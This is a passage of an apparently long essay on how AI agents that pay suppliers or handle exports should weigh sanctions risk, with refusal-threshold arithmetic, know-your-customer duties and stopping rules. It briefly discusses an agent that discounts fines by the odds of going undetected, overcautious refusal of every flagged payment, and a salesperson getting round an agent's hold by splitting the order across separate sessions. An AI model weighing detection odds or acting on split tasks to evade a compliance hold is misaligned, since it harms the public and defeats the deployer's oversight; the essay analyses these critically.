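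An investigator could check whether the footnote mattered by running the agent many times with it and many times without it. If the agent pays just as often either way, the fact played no part in the decision, and the agent resembles a clerk who had the page in front of him but didn't take it in. This result would be a good reason to call the deployer's system careless, but not to call the payment willful.

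So the suggestion works better as a rule about information than as a rule about knowledge. The log shows what information the agent had, and the court then asks what a reasonable person with that information would have concluded. *Lane and Letts* likewise applies a reasonable person's judgment to what the accused knew. The footnote and the three shareholdings would then count against the deployer to the extent that a reasonable reader with the agent's abilities would have noticed and connected them. The competitor's false email would only be a reason to check.

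If everything an agent reads can count against its deployer, the deployer has a reason to let it read less. Willful blindness covers only the worst cases, because it requires the deployer to believe there is probably something to find. It doesn't cover a deployer that restricts its agent's reading out of general caution. For civil fines, though, OFAC already considers what a company should have known from readily available information, so the restriction may not protect the deployer.

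### Payments that no human sees

American officials may avoid most of these puzzles by asking about the people around the agent. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that makes a routine stablecoin payment to one of two wallets that OFAC had recently linked to Iran's central bank. A stablecoin is a digital token that keeps a fixed value, usually one dollar. US law enforcement and the token's issuer had frozen about $344 million connected with those wallets.

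The authors, lawyers at a New York firm, two of them former federal prosecutors, doubt that liability will depend on whether software can consent to be an agent. They expect officials to look at three things:

- **Control:** who put money in the wallet, set the agent's permissions, ran the system that signs each transaction, and could have blocked the payment.
- **Knowledge:** who had, or could have had, data on the wallet's risk, the recipient's identity and location, the results of sanctions screening, and any other red flags.
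- **Benefit:** who gained from the payment or from using an agent to make it.

On this analysis, the deployer faces the greatest risk of liability if it funds the wallet, sets the agent's goals and spending limits, or benefits from the payment. A wallet provider that holds the money or signs the transactions may also be liable if it fails to screen them, and so may a stablecoin issuer that can freeze tokens. The risk is lowest for people who wrote code that nobody can now change or control.

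"Could have had" makes the second factor much broader than actual knowledge. It is close to "reason to know", and it can be applied to people and companies without deciding what the agent knew. If the manufacturer paid for its machine parts this way, it would have funded the wallet, written the agent's instructions and received the parts. It could also have bought data linking the supplier's wallet to the listed man, if such data existed. A criminal case would still require a willful violation. Enzer and colleagues expect prosecutors to rely on willful blindness against a deployer that knows its agent deals with poorly vetted parties in risky places and deliberately avoids screening them.

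These are predictions by lawyers who advise companies on avoiding liability, written in July 2026 in anticipation of the first enforcement action. The three factors are also more useful for predicting whom officials will pursue than for determining when the agent should have stopped. A manufacturer that meets all three may have had a 60 percent or a 1 percent chance of paying a listed man, and under the American civil rule it is liable either way if the money reached him.

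## Calculating how likely a violation must be before refusal

Whether a 1 percent chance of paying a listed man is too high depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let R be the cost of a wrongful refusal, L the cost of a missed violation, and p the probability that the payment is unlawful. Refusing is a mistake only if the payment was lawful, so it costs (1 − p) × R on average. Paying is a mistake only if the payment was unlawful, so it costs p × L on average. Refusing is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × R, which is the same as

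p > R / (R + L)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues want a law-following agent to judge whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law", and this formula is one way to define "undue".

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the idea to an 1884 paper by Peirce on the value of tornado forecasts. Pauker and Kassirer brought it into medicine in 1975, to decide when to treat a patient who might not be ill. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to chatbots. For example, if a wrong answer loses 99 points and a right one gains one, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent confident.

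The formula assumes that the agent's probability estimate is accurate, that the agent can only pay or refuse, and that the deployer cares about average costs. A company that one large fine would bankrupt should be more cautious than the formula suggests.

Another assumption is that correct decisions have no cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out a more general version for computer classifiers, in which every combination of decision and outcome has its own cost and the best decision has the lowest expected cost.

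Finally, the formula assumes that the costs do not depend on the probability. *The threshold model revisited* treats situations where they do as a separate problem. Sanctions fall into this category because OFAC's fines depend heavily on recklessness and awareness. An agent that pays despite a 20 percent suspicion therefore risks a larger fine than one that pays with a 0.1 percent suspicion.

### A million payments, fifty of them unlawful

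The figures in this example are illustrative. A large company's agent handles 1,000,000 payments a year, of which 50 are unlawful. Screening software catches 95 percent of the unlawful payments and wrongly flags 2 percent of the lawful ones. On average, a year looks like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Lawful | 19,999 | 979,951 | 999,950 |

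The software produces about 47 true alerts and 20,000 false ones, so an alert means a 0.24 percent chance of a violation. The software is quite accurate, but it wrongly flags 2 percent of lawful payments, which outnumber unlawful ones by about 20,000 to one. An alert still raises the probability of a violation about 47-fold, from 0.005 percent to 0.24 percent.

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $2,000 in late parts, staff time and the supplier's lost business, and a missed violation costs $380,000, which is close to the American maximum fine for a payment of this size. The threshold for refusal is then a 2,000 / 382,000, or 0.52 percent, chance of a violation. A payment with an alert has a lower chance than that. On average, paying costs $900 and refusing costs $1,995, so an agent with only these two options should pay despite the alert.

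### What a $20 question is worth

The agent can also ask. Suppose that for $20 it can get the supplier's shareholder register and compare it with public filings. This inquiry catches 90 percent of unlawful payments, and wrongly fails 5 percent of lawful ones because, for example, a filing is out of date. If the agent pays when the supplier passes and refuses when it fails, the expected cost has three parts:

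- $20 for the inquiry
- $90 for violations that pass (0.24% × 10% × $380,000)
- $100 for lawful payments that fail (99.76% × 5% × $2,000)

The total is $210, less than a quarter of the cost of paying at once. A pass lowers the probability of a violation to 0.025 percent. A failure raises it to about 4 percent, well above the threshold, although 24 of every 25 suppliers that fail have done nothing wrong.

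Over a year, leaving out the price of the screening software, the choice makes a large difference:

| Policy | Missed violations | Wrongful refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything, with no screening | 50 | 0 | $19.0 million |
| Refuse every payment with an alert | 2.5 | 19,999 | $40.9 million |
| Ask after every alert and refuse if the supplier fails | 7.25 | 1,000 | $5.2 million |

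Refusing every alert costs more than twice as much as not screening at all. But it prevents the most violations, so a company that counted only missed violations would think it was the best policy.

Economists use "value of information" to mean how much an answer improves a decision. Here the answer reduces the expected cost from $900 to $190, not counting the $20 fee. The agent should therefore be willing to spend up to about $710 on it, enough to pay for some of a compliance officer's time.

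Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that makes this calculation before each question. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping against agents that kept asking until their confidence reached a fixed level. It did as well or better in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the fixed levels by hand for each task. But the people in those tasks, unlike a sanctioned supplier, wanted the agent to get the right answer.

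A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* notes that a doctor has no reason to run a tuberculosis test if they would treat the patient even after a negative result. Böttcher and Felder give formulas for the range of probabilities in which a test is worthwhile. With the figures above, the $20 inquiry is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is between about 0.035 percent and 4.7 percent. The agent should pay without asking below that range, as it should for payments with no alert, and refuse without asking above it.

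A supplier that has failed one inquiry has a 4.1 percent chance of being unlawful, still inside that range. A second inquiry of the same quality would therefore be worth making, at an expected cost of about $1,670 compared with $1,920 for refusing immediately. This is true only if the second inquiry can go wrong for different reasons than the first, because comparing the same register with the same out-of-date filing would add no information.

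### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one figure in the example and shows the expected cost after an alert.

| Change | Pay | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $1,995 | $210 | Ask |
| 5 unlawful payments a year | $90 | $2,000 | $129 | Pay |
| 500 unlawful payments a year | $8,820 | $1,954 | $1,000 | Ask |
| Missed violation costs $25,000 | $59 | $1,995 | $126 | Pay |
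| Missed violation costs $10 million | $23,695 | $1,995 | $2,489 | Refuse |
| Wrongful refusal costs $100 | $900 | $100 | $115 | Refuse |
| Wrongful refusal costs $20,000 | $900 | $19,953 | $1,108 | Pay |
| Inquiry catches only 10% of violations | $900 | $1,995 | $930 | Pay |

The last row describes a supplier that is good at forging documents, like the alleged server smugglers with their dummy machines. Asking such a supplier is barely better than guessing, so the agent needs evidence that the supplier doesn't control. Without that evidence, the agent should still pay under the formula, which is an uncomfortable result.

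The number of unlawful payments is the hardest input to find, because a company cannot count the violations it never noticed. It could investigate a random sample of payments thoroughly, but at a rate of 50 in a million, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The 0.24 percent could easily be several times too high or too low, but asking remains the cheapest option at any probability from a seventh of that figure to nearly 20 times it.

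### Keeping the arithmetic out of the model

Writing the threshold into an agent's instructions may not make the language model follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave trivia questions to 12 versions of small open models and instructed each to answer only if its chance of being right was above a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent reduced the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when a higher threshold should have increased it.

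Larger models have had related problems. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for errors made frequent abstention the best strategy. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained more often when it was less confident. With no threshold in its instructions, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77 percent confidence. A payments agent with a similar habit would pay a supplier even if it thought there was a 20 percent chance that the payment was unlawful.

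The newest models may well do better, but a deployer doesn't need to rely on that. The agent can collect the evidence, and a few lines of code can calculate the probability and compare it with the threshold. The estimates must still suit the payments being checked. When Moon adjusted a model's confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, an external threshold of 75 percent did worse than offering the model the option to abstain.

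### Whose losses count

L could be the fine the deployer expects to pay or the harm to the public, and the choice changes what the agent does. If L is the $25,000 starting fine for an ordinary violation, the agent pays after an alert without asking any questions. If the agent also factors in a 90 percent chance of going undetected, L falls to $2,500 and the threshold rises to 44 percent. That agent is close to an "AI henchman". A law-following agent should not lower L to account for the chance of going undetected.

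Harm to the public is the better measure, since the rule exists to prevent it, but nobody knows how much harm a listed man does with $18,000. The statutory maximum penalty is a rough substitute that at least comes from a legislature, although the same $377,700 limit applies to a $500 payment and a $150,000 one.

If L includes the public's losses, R must include the supplier's. A company that refuses a small supplier may lose only $100, while the supplier loses a month's income. If R were set at $100, the agent would refuse all 20,000 flagged payments without asking. Compliance statistics can omit this kind of loss. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), simulated agents had to make amends whenever a cube entered a forbidden area. For one agent, 68 of 129 recorded violations were errors in perceiving the cube's position, and no compliance measure counted the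 amends it made for them.

Doctors also have trouble agreeing on such numbers. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that, despite several attempts, there is no consensus on the best way to set a treatment threshold. The choice of R and L is a judgment the deployer should answer for, and it shouldn't be left to the agent during a task.

### Prices and prohibitions

A more basic objection is that putting a dollar figure on a violation turns a prohibition into a fee. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the classic law-and-economics account of the difference, defines a price as what people pay to do something permitted and a sanction as the penalty for doing something forbidden. According to a summary on the teaching site Living Economics, a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump when they cross into forbidden conduct, which reinforces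 most people's tendency to obey.

Some scholars have treated sanctions as prices. According to Mokhiber's hostile account in *Rotten to the Core*, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers not only may but should break antitrust rules when it is profitable. An agent built on that view would compare the profit from an illegal deal with the fine and go ahead if the profit was larger.

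The refusal formula ignores the profit from an unlawful payment, because R is the cost of turning away a *lawful* one. If the agent is certain that the payment is unlawful, refusing costs zero and paying costs L, so it refuses however profitable the deal is. The assumption that a correct refusal costs nothing keeps the agent from treating the penalty as a fee worth paying if the deal is profitable enough. A deployer that counted lost profits from unlawful sales as a cost of refusing would remove that protection.

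Part of the objection still holds, because a company that adopts the third policy in the table knows it will make about seven unlawful payments a year and accepts them to avoid refusing thousands of lawful suppliers. Anyone who thinks a prohibition should never be broken for convenience will dislike that. But a company can be sure of making no unlawful payments only if it makes no payments at all, and governments that sanction a few thousand people do not expect everyone else to stop trading.

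The objection is stronger where the law already specifies when to stop, as the EU's asset freeze does. A favorable result from the formula is no defense there. An agent should therefore use the formula only when its belief that a violation would occur is below the level set by the rule.

### Why uncertain rules make companies too careful

Uncertainty about the law is one reason deployers may choose a lower threshold than the formula gives. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) studies companies that must choose how careful to be before they know how much care a court will require. In its main model, a company pays for all the harm it caused if it took less care than the court requires, and pays nothing otherwise.

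Suppose a company could spend another $10,000 on precautions that would prevent $10,000 of harm. For society, this is the point at which to stop. If the company causes $1 million of harm and has a 30 percent chance of liability, the precautions save it 30 percent of $10,000, or $3,000, in expected damages. If they also make the company look more careful and so reduce its chance of liability by two percentage points, they save it another $20,000. The company saves $23,000 by spending $10,000, so it will keep buying precautions even when they cost more than the harm they prevent.

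If the precautions reduced the chance of liability by only half a percentage point, they would save the company only $8,000, so it would not buy them. Uncertainty can therefore lead to too little care as well as too much. Calfee and Craswell found that too much care is more likely when the penalty for a slight violation is large. Risk aversion also pushes companies toward too much care.

Strict liability should in theory avoid this problem, because a company that always pays for the harm it causes gains nothing by looking careful. But OFAC's penalties bring it back, since the starting fine for the invoice rises by $352,700 if officials call the violation egregious. Making that finding one percentage point less likely is worth about $3,500 to a company that has made an unlawful payment, so the company could gain from a step such as keeping a record of refused customers, even if the step prevents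 no violations.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) concludes that greater uncertainty about either the law or the facts harms businesses when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement.

### Refusing people because of their group

The formula gives the same result whether the probability comes from a document about this supplier or a statistic about similar suppliers. Suppose 0.6 percent of payments to companies from a certain country are unlawful. That is above the 0.52 percent threshold, so an agent that could only pay or refuse would refuse to pay every company from that country, even though 994 of every 1,000 payments it refused would be lawful.

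The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a well-known version of the problem in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. If the organizer sues one spectator at random, there is a 50.1 percent chance that he sneaked in, yet most people think it would be unjust to hold him liable. The evidence is not specific to him and would be the same if he had paid.

One argument for using statistics is that all evidence about hidden facts is partly statistical. The 0.24 percent probability after an alert depends on how many payments are unlawful overall, and an agent that ignored this would greatly overestimate the danger. But a supplier can answer a suspicion about its owners with its own records, whereas it can't do anything about other companies from the same country.

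The agent can usually avoid the dilemma by questioning the supplier. When the probability of a violation is 0.6 percent, the $20 inquiry has an expected cost of $347, compared with $1,988 for refusing. A sensible rule is to let group statistics prompt an inquiry but to refuse only on evidence specific to the supplier, such as a failed inquiry. This is still not entirely fair, because honest companies from that country must answer more questions, and one in 20 of those questioned will wrongly fail.

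The agent may also use a group trait without anyone intending it. Lawfare gives the example of a model that learns in training that men commit more violent crime, and then refuses a man's request when it would have granted the same request from a woman. This could break discrimination law, especially where the law covers a practice's effects as well as its purpose. A deployer that calculates probabilities in separate code can at least see which traits the code uses.

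### One error, repeated

The formula applies to one payment at a time, which is reasonable when different people make different mistakes. Suppose a lawful supplier has ten customers, each of which wrongly refuses 2 percent of lawful suppliers. If their errors are independent, the supplier has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one customer and practically no chance of losing all ten. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the supplier has a 2 percent chance of losing all of them. The average number of refusals is the same in both cases, but losing all ten customers could close the business. R is higher when everyone uses the same model, so the threshold should be higher too.

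Using different models helps less than one might expect because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

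Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If they had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Comparing this with random ranking exaggerates the problem, because good employers would also agree about the weakest applicants. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader criticism that estimates of excessive agreement can almost disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline.

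A second opinion is also weaker evidence when it tends to share the first one's errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the payments example, failing two independent inquiries would raise the probability of a violation from 4 percent to 43 percent. If the same model judged both inquiries and misread the same filing each time, the probability would stay at 4 percent, and an agent that reported 43 percent would be badly overconfident.

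Missed violations can repeat in the same way. A smuggler who finds a company structure that one agent overlooks can use it with every business that runs the same agent, so L is higher too. But once someone finds a shared error, one update can fix it everywhere, which is much faster than retraining thousands of clerks.

### Fixed and variable thresholds

A deployer could set one threshold for everything, or let it vary with the stakes and with how easily someone can undo a mistake. Medicine does the latter. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. With invented costs, the formula gives equally varied answers for an agent:

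| Transaction | R | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs declaration that the importer can correct later | $2,000 | $500 | 80% |
| Supplier's invoice | $2,000 | $380,000 | 0.52% |
| Machine that could make missile parts | $20,000 | $50 million | 0.04% |

No single threshold suits all three. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 percent, an agent would refuse thousands of customs declarations over errors that cost little to correct, and would allow machine sales that it would refuse under the formula. Refusing can also cause permanent harm, for example to a patient who goes without a necessary drug, so a pharmacy's agent should give R a much higher value than a parts buyer's agent would.

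The table also shows why a variable threshold needs limits. An importer that files a declaration it thinks is 70 percent likely to be false is not taking reasonable care, so the legal standard must override the 80 percent threshold. At the 0.04 percent threshold, an agent would refuse many sales that the law allows, because it could rarely be that sure about a new customer. When the threshold is that low, the exporter should be willing to pay for a much better inquiry than a $20 one.

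A fixed threshold is easy to audit and treats similar suppliers alike, and an employee in a hurry cannot talk the agent into a lower estimate of L. A few bands, such as one for correctable errors, one for ordinary payments and one for weapons-related goods, would keep most of these advantages. The bands can be rough. In the payments example, asking remains the best response to an alert for any L between about $56,000 and $7.9 million. The deployer's compliance staff should set the bands in advance, and the agent should not be able to change them.

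## Asking questions first, and knowing when to stop

The $20 inquiry in the payments example always ended in a pass or a failure. Real answers are less clear-cut, and an agent has to decide whether to ask, whom to ask, and when an answer is good enough. Regulators long ago set rules on this for people who act on facts that others supply.

### The "Know Your Customer" steps for exporters

The most detailed procedure is in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, which dates from 1996 and advises exporters in six steps.

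The first is to look for red flags, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer declining installation that the price already includes, or a machine built for 120 volts going to a country that uses 220. By November 2024 the list had 19 entries. One of the more specific ones describes a customer who orders enough parts to service a hundred pieces of military equipment when the exporter knows the destination country has only two of them.

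When there is a red flag, an exporter must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination. Otherwise, the exporter may rely on what the customer says without verifying it, unless a particular rule requires more, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 chip rule does.

Third, the exporter must not cut off information that would normally reach it. A policy of avoiding bad news gives no protection and usually counts against the company when BIS sets a penalty. Fourth, employees need a way to report what they learn to senior officials who can evaluate it. Fifth, the exporter reassesses everything after asking. It may ship if the answers explain the red flag, but if they don't and it ships anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

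If doubts remain, the last step is to drop the deal or send all the information to BIS, usually as a license application. ST&R, a trade law firm, lists requesting an advisory opinion as another option. Either request may take patience, since *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

Sellers may rely on what customers tell them, but this protects them only under rules where liability depends on what the seller knew. It is therefore no defense to a civil penalty for selling to a company on the Entity List that disguised its identity.

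Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company, asked questions but kept shipping before resolving its doubts. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* describes its $1 million settlement in August 2026 over about $265,000 of parts for machines that make drink cans. The company had screened its Russian customer against government lists and found no match, but exporting the parts to Russia required a license regardless of the buyer. In December 2024 its bank refused payments connected with the customer. The company sensibly contacted the bank and consulted export lawyers, but it didn't suspend the business. In January it asked whether the customer would reissue its orders in a partner's name. Two more shipments followed, with instructions that named a Turkish middleman as the "direct consumer". BIS charged those two as knowing violations.

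An agent can easily repeat this mistake if one process sends the question while another releases the goods. Asking about a red flag should automatically put the order on hold.

### Tax preparers, importers and customs brokers

Tax preparers work almost entirely from facts their clients supply. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers, generally allows practitioners to rely on a client's information in good faith without verifying it (eCFR, *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*). But they must make reasonable inquiries if the information appears incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent with another important fact. The Tax Adviser (2010) explains that preparers need not audit a client's books.

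Suppose a client claims $12,000 in car expenses for a delivery business but reports no income from deliveries. The preparer has to ask. A client who claims a believable $1,200 gives the preparer no reason to ask, although that figure may be false too.

A separate Treasury regulation requires more of preparers for the earned income credit, the child tax credit and a few other benefits. The preparer must complete an eligibility checklist, write down any further questions and answers at the time, and keep the records for three years. In one of the regulation's examples, a 22-year-old wants to claim two sons aged 10 and 11. Her answers are possible but odd, so the preparer must ask how the boys are related to her. These credits can pay a family more than the tax it owes, and they depend on household facts that the government cannot easily see.

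Importers get less benefit of the doubt. Federal law requires them to use reasonable care when they declare goods, and Barzilay (2001) held in *United States v. Golden Ship Trading Company* that taking the exporter's word is not enough. Joanne Wu had formed a company to import T-shirts from a man who told her he had a factory in the Dominican Republic. The factory only sewed sleeves onto shirts made in China. Wu hired a licensed customs broker and signed declarations that the shirts were Dominican, but she testified that she had never asked where the fabric came from.

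Wu argued that no check of hers would have uncovered the fraud, because it had taken a team of customs investigators to do so. The judge called this reasoning circular. Reasonable care might not have revealed the truth, but Wu could not rely on the claim that a check she never attempted would probably have failed. If she had asked where the shirts came from, or at least looked into the exporter's business, she would have had an argument.

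This is a problem for the refusal formula, under which an agent should skip an inquiry that catches only 10 percent of violations. Under *Golden Ship*, an importer that skips every such inquiry is negligent if the goods turn out to be Chinese. An agent preparing customs declarations should therefore make some attempt to verify origin even when it expects to learn little.

Customs brokers file declarations for importers. Under eCFR's *Responsible supervision and control*, once a broker knows of a client's error, the broker must tell the client promptly, advise on how to correct it, and keep a record of that advice.

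| Who | When they may rely on others | What triggers further inquiry or action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | When there is no red flag | A red flag or a specific rule | Documents and communications about the export |
| Tax preparer, most returns | When acting in good faith | Information that appears wrong, incomplete or inconsistent | None specified in the reliance rule |
| Tax preparer, certain credits | After completing the checklist | The same, judged as a well-informed preparer would | Questions and answers, written down at the time |
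| Importer | After some attempt to verify | Every import | Import records |
| Customs broker | Generally, unless the broker knows the information is false | A known error by the client | The advice to the client |

Most of these people can rely on what they are told by default, must ask when something specific looks wrong, and should be able to show afterward what they did. Importers, however, must make some effort even when nothing looks wrong. The default makes sense where most customers are honest and verifying everything would do more harm than good, but less so where the person supplying the facts gains from lying and the person relying on them could easily check.

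### Questions for the principal and the counterparty

An agent should usually ask its principal first. *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without explaining how. Instructions to pay or ship also leave out details, which the employee who gave them can often supply in a minute. Asking internally also avoids offending a supplier over a doubt that a colleague could clear up.

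| Doubt | Ask the principal | Ask the counterparty | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns a supplier | Who approved it, and what did they see? | Who owns the company, through which other companies? | Shareholder records that the agent gets from the registry |
| Who will use a machine | How did this customer find us? | Who will use it, where, and for what? | Confirmation from the user, through contact details found independently |
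| A late change of recipient | Who asked for the change? | Why did it change? | A reason that fits the original order, confirmed by the first recipient |
| Where goods were made | Has anyone visited the factory? | Where did each stage of production happen? | Production records and invoices for the raw materials |

An agent's questions to a counterparty should not reveal which answer would clear the order. "Who owns you?" is better than "Can you confirm that no sanctioned person owns you?" because it requires names that the agent can check, while the second question invites a yes. Exporters can put some of these questions in the paperwork from the start. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) advises them to add language on ownership by listed companies to their standard terms and end-user certificates.

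The evidence has to address the specific red flag. If the bakery explains that its owner also runs an engraving shop, a business listing and photographs of the shop help explain the lasers. A signed promise to use the lasers lawfully does not, because a smuggler would sign it just as readily. BIS's *Know your customer guidance* describes a satisfactory explanation as one that supports both the customer's good faith and the legitimacy of the transaction, so proof that the shop exists may not be enough if it has no use for six lasers.

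An assurance without supporting evidence is enough when nothing looks wrong, the person giving it is in a position to know, and the rule allows the agent to rely on it. For example, an established customer's statement that it will use a replacement pump in its own factory is normally enough, but not if the same statement comes from a reseller founded last spring that wants the pump sent to a freight forwarder.

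The log should let someone else reconstruct the decision. It should include the red flag as the agent first saw it, the exact questions, the answers and who gave them, the date and source of each search (including searches that found nothing), and the reason for the final decision. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, advises exporters to keep copies of all documents and communications. The agent should write its entry before the outcome is known, since an explanation written after an investigation begins is worth much less.

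A log can also show when an error became known. Under the customs penalty statute, as published by govinfo, an electronic system's unintentional repetition of a clerical error is not a pattern of negligence. That clause might protect an agent that copied one mistyped code into 500 declarations, but probably not one that misjudged the origin of 500 shipments, because judging origin is not clerical work. Further repetition of the typing error is hard to excuse once someone has noticed it.

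No list of questions will suit every case. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) warns in its reasonable-care checklist, reproduced by the customs broker Shapiro, that neither CBP nor importers can develop a foolproof checklist.

### When another search costs almost nothing

People stop investigating because they run out of time or money. An AI agent needs little of either to run another hundred searches, and it will eventually find something that looks suspicious about most companies, such as a director with the same surname as a listed man, an address shared with 200 other businesses, or an old lawsuit.

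Suppose each search has a 5 percent chance of finding a weak warning about a lawful supplier and a 10 percent chance of finding one about an unlawful supplier. After 20 independent searches, 64 percent of lawful suppliers will have at least one warning. An agent that refused whenever it found one would refuse most of the lawful suppliers it investigated.

A more careful agent would go wrong if it remembered the warnings and forgot the clean searches. Each warning doubles the odds that a supplier is unlawful, but each clean search lowers them by about 5 percent. For a supplier that starts with a 0.24 percent chance of being unlawful, like those with an alert in the payments example, the difference is large:

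| Warnings in 20 searches | Chance of a violation, counting only warnings | Chance of a violation, counting every search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 0.94% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 1.86% | 0.75% |

One warning in 20 searches is mildly reassuring, because 20 searches find an average of one warning for a lawful supplier and two for an unlawful one. At the earlier refusal threshold of 0.52 percent, an agent that counted only warnings would refuse after two warnings and turn away 26 percent of lawful suppliers. An agent that counted every search would refuse after three warnings and turn away 8 percent. It would stop only 32 percent of unlawful suppliers instead of 61 percent, but the first agent's extra refusals would do more harm than the violations they prevented.

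The problem can be worse in practice because real searches are not independent. Ten websites may repeat one newspaper's mistake, for example. The agent should also decide when it will stop before it starts searching. Otherwise, it could keep searching until it found a problem or, if its training rewarded finishing tasks, stop at the first reassuring result.

The deployer should decide in advance which ordinary checks each kind of transaction requires. The agent completes those checks, follows up each red flag until evidence explains it, and then stops, even if it could search further. It also stops when no remaining question is worth the time or money needed to answer it. If time or money runs out while a red flag is still unexplained, the agent does not treat the transaction as cleared and hands it over to a person.

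Some existing rules contain limits of this kind. BIS's default of reliance is one, and Circular 230 has another. When the tax authority requests records that neither a practitioner nor the client holds, the practitioner must ask the client who might have them, but need not ask anyone else or verify the answer. Another provision of the circular forbids unreasonable delay.

Customs law is less helpful. *What to Take from 2018* (2018), by a customs lawyer writing about a case called *United States v. Univar*, asks how many times an importer must put the same question to an exporter before it can legally rely on the answer. The lawyer thinks careless or naïve importers are often left to pay the penalty for an exporter's lie. The BIS slides have a page headed "What is Acceptable Risk?" with nothing else on it. (The presenters presumably said something.)

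A court may also judge the stopping point by what other companies do. Lawfare reports research finding that jurors deciding whether someone was negligent give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models showed the same tendency. If most companies' agents run 50 searches per supplier, a company that stops at 20 could look careless even if the other 30 are useless. A regulator could prevent that by publishing a standard amount of checking for ordinary transactions.

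A good objection to a stopping rule is that evaders can use it to work out how far they have to go. If an agent traces ownership through two holding companies and stops, a smuggler can add a third. The objection applies most strongly to insiders, who can look up the rule.

Random deeper checks are a partial safeguard. If the agent examines a random 5 percent of transactions much more thoroughly, someone who makes 12 unlawful payments a year has a 46 percent chance of facing at least one such check. Employees should not be able to predict which transactions it will pick. The stopping rule should limit only the agent's own searching, so the agent has to reopen a finished file if a new warning arrives by email.

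Random checks do little to stop a smuggler who needs only one shipment, since that shipment has a 95 percent chance of escaping them. Inquiries about weapons-related goods therefore need to continue much longer, and perhaps include a site visit. For ordinary invoices, a fixed limit on inquiries, combined with random checks, is still better than endless searching, which delays thousands of lawful suppliers and may never find an owner who left no records.

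### When no single agent sees the whole order

A principal can get around a careful agent by dividing the work. Suppose the agent puts the order for four milling machines on hold because the reseller won't name its customers. The salesperson opens a new session and asks an agent to find a distributor in Istanbul that can receive industrial machinery. In another session, a second agent prepares the distributor's invoice, and a third agent books onward freight. Each job looks normal, and none of these three agents knows about the hold.

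When evidence is divided among agents, each can miss a strong suspicion that the combined evidence would raise. Suppose the chance of diversion is 0.5 percent before any clues appear, and each of four independent clues triples the odds. An agent that sees one clue would estimate a 1.5 percent chance, while an agent that sees all four would estimate 29 percent. In the Container Manufacturing case, BIS considered the bank's refusal, the new deal structure, the middlemen and the altered shipping documents together. A company should expect BIS to do the same even if its agents see such clues separately.

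This can happen without bad intent, because a coordinating agent often splits a large job among several others and gives each only the instructions it needs.

The best remedy is a shared file for each transaction that every agent must read before acting. Agents should be able to find the file by goods, address or person, because a salesperson can easily give an order a new number. An open red flag should stay in the file until someone with authority resolves it, and no agent should be able to leave it out of a summary. An agent asked to handle one part of an export should also ask what the whole job is and who will finally receive the goods.

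A shared file doesn't help when the fragments go to different companies. Exporters and freight forwarders have some protection because each can watch the other for signs of trouble. Kawasaki and colleagues tell forwarders to be wary when an unconnected company in a third country pays for the shipment, and exporters to be wary when a forwarder uses their details for unauthorized filings. But if the salesperson uses three unrelated AI services and lies to each about the purpose, probably none of them will discover the plan. Responsibility then has to rest with the salesperson, who knows all of it.

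### Agents designed not to find out

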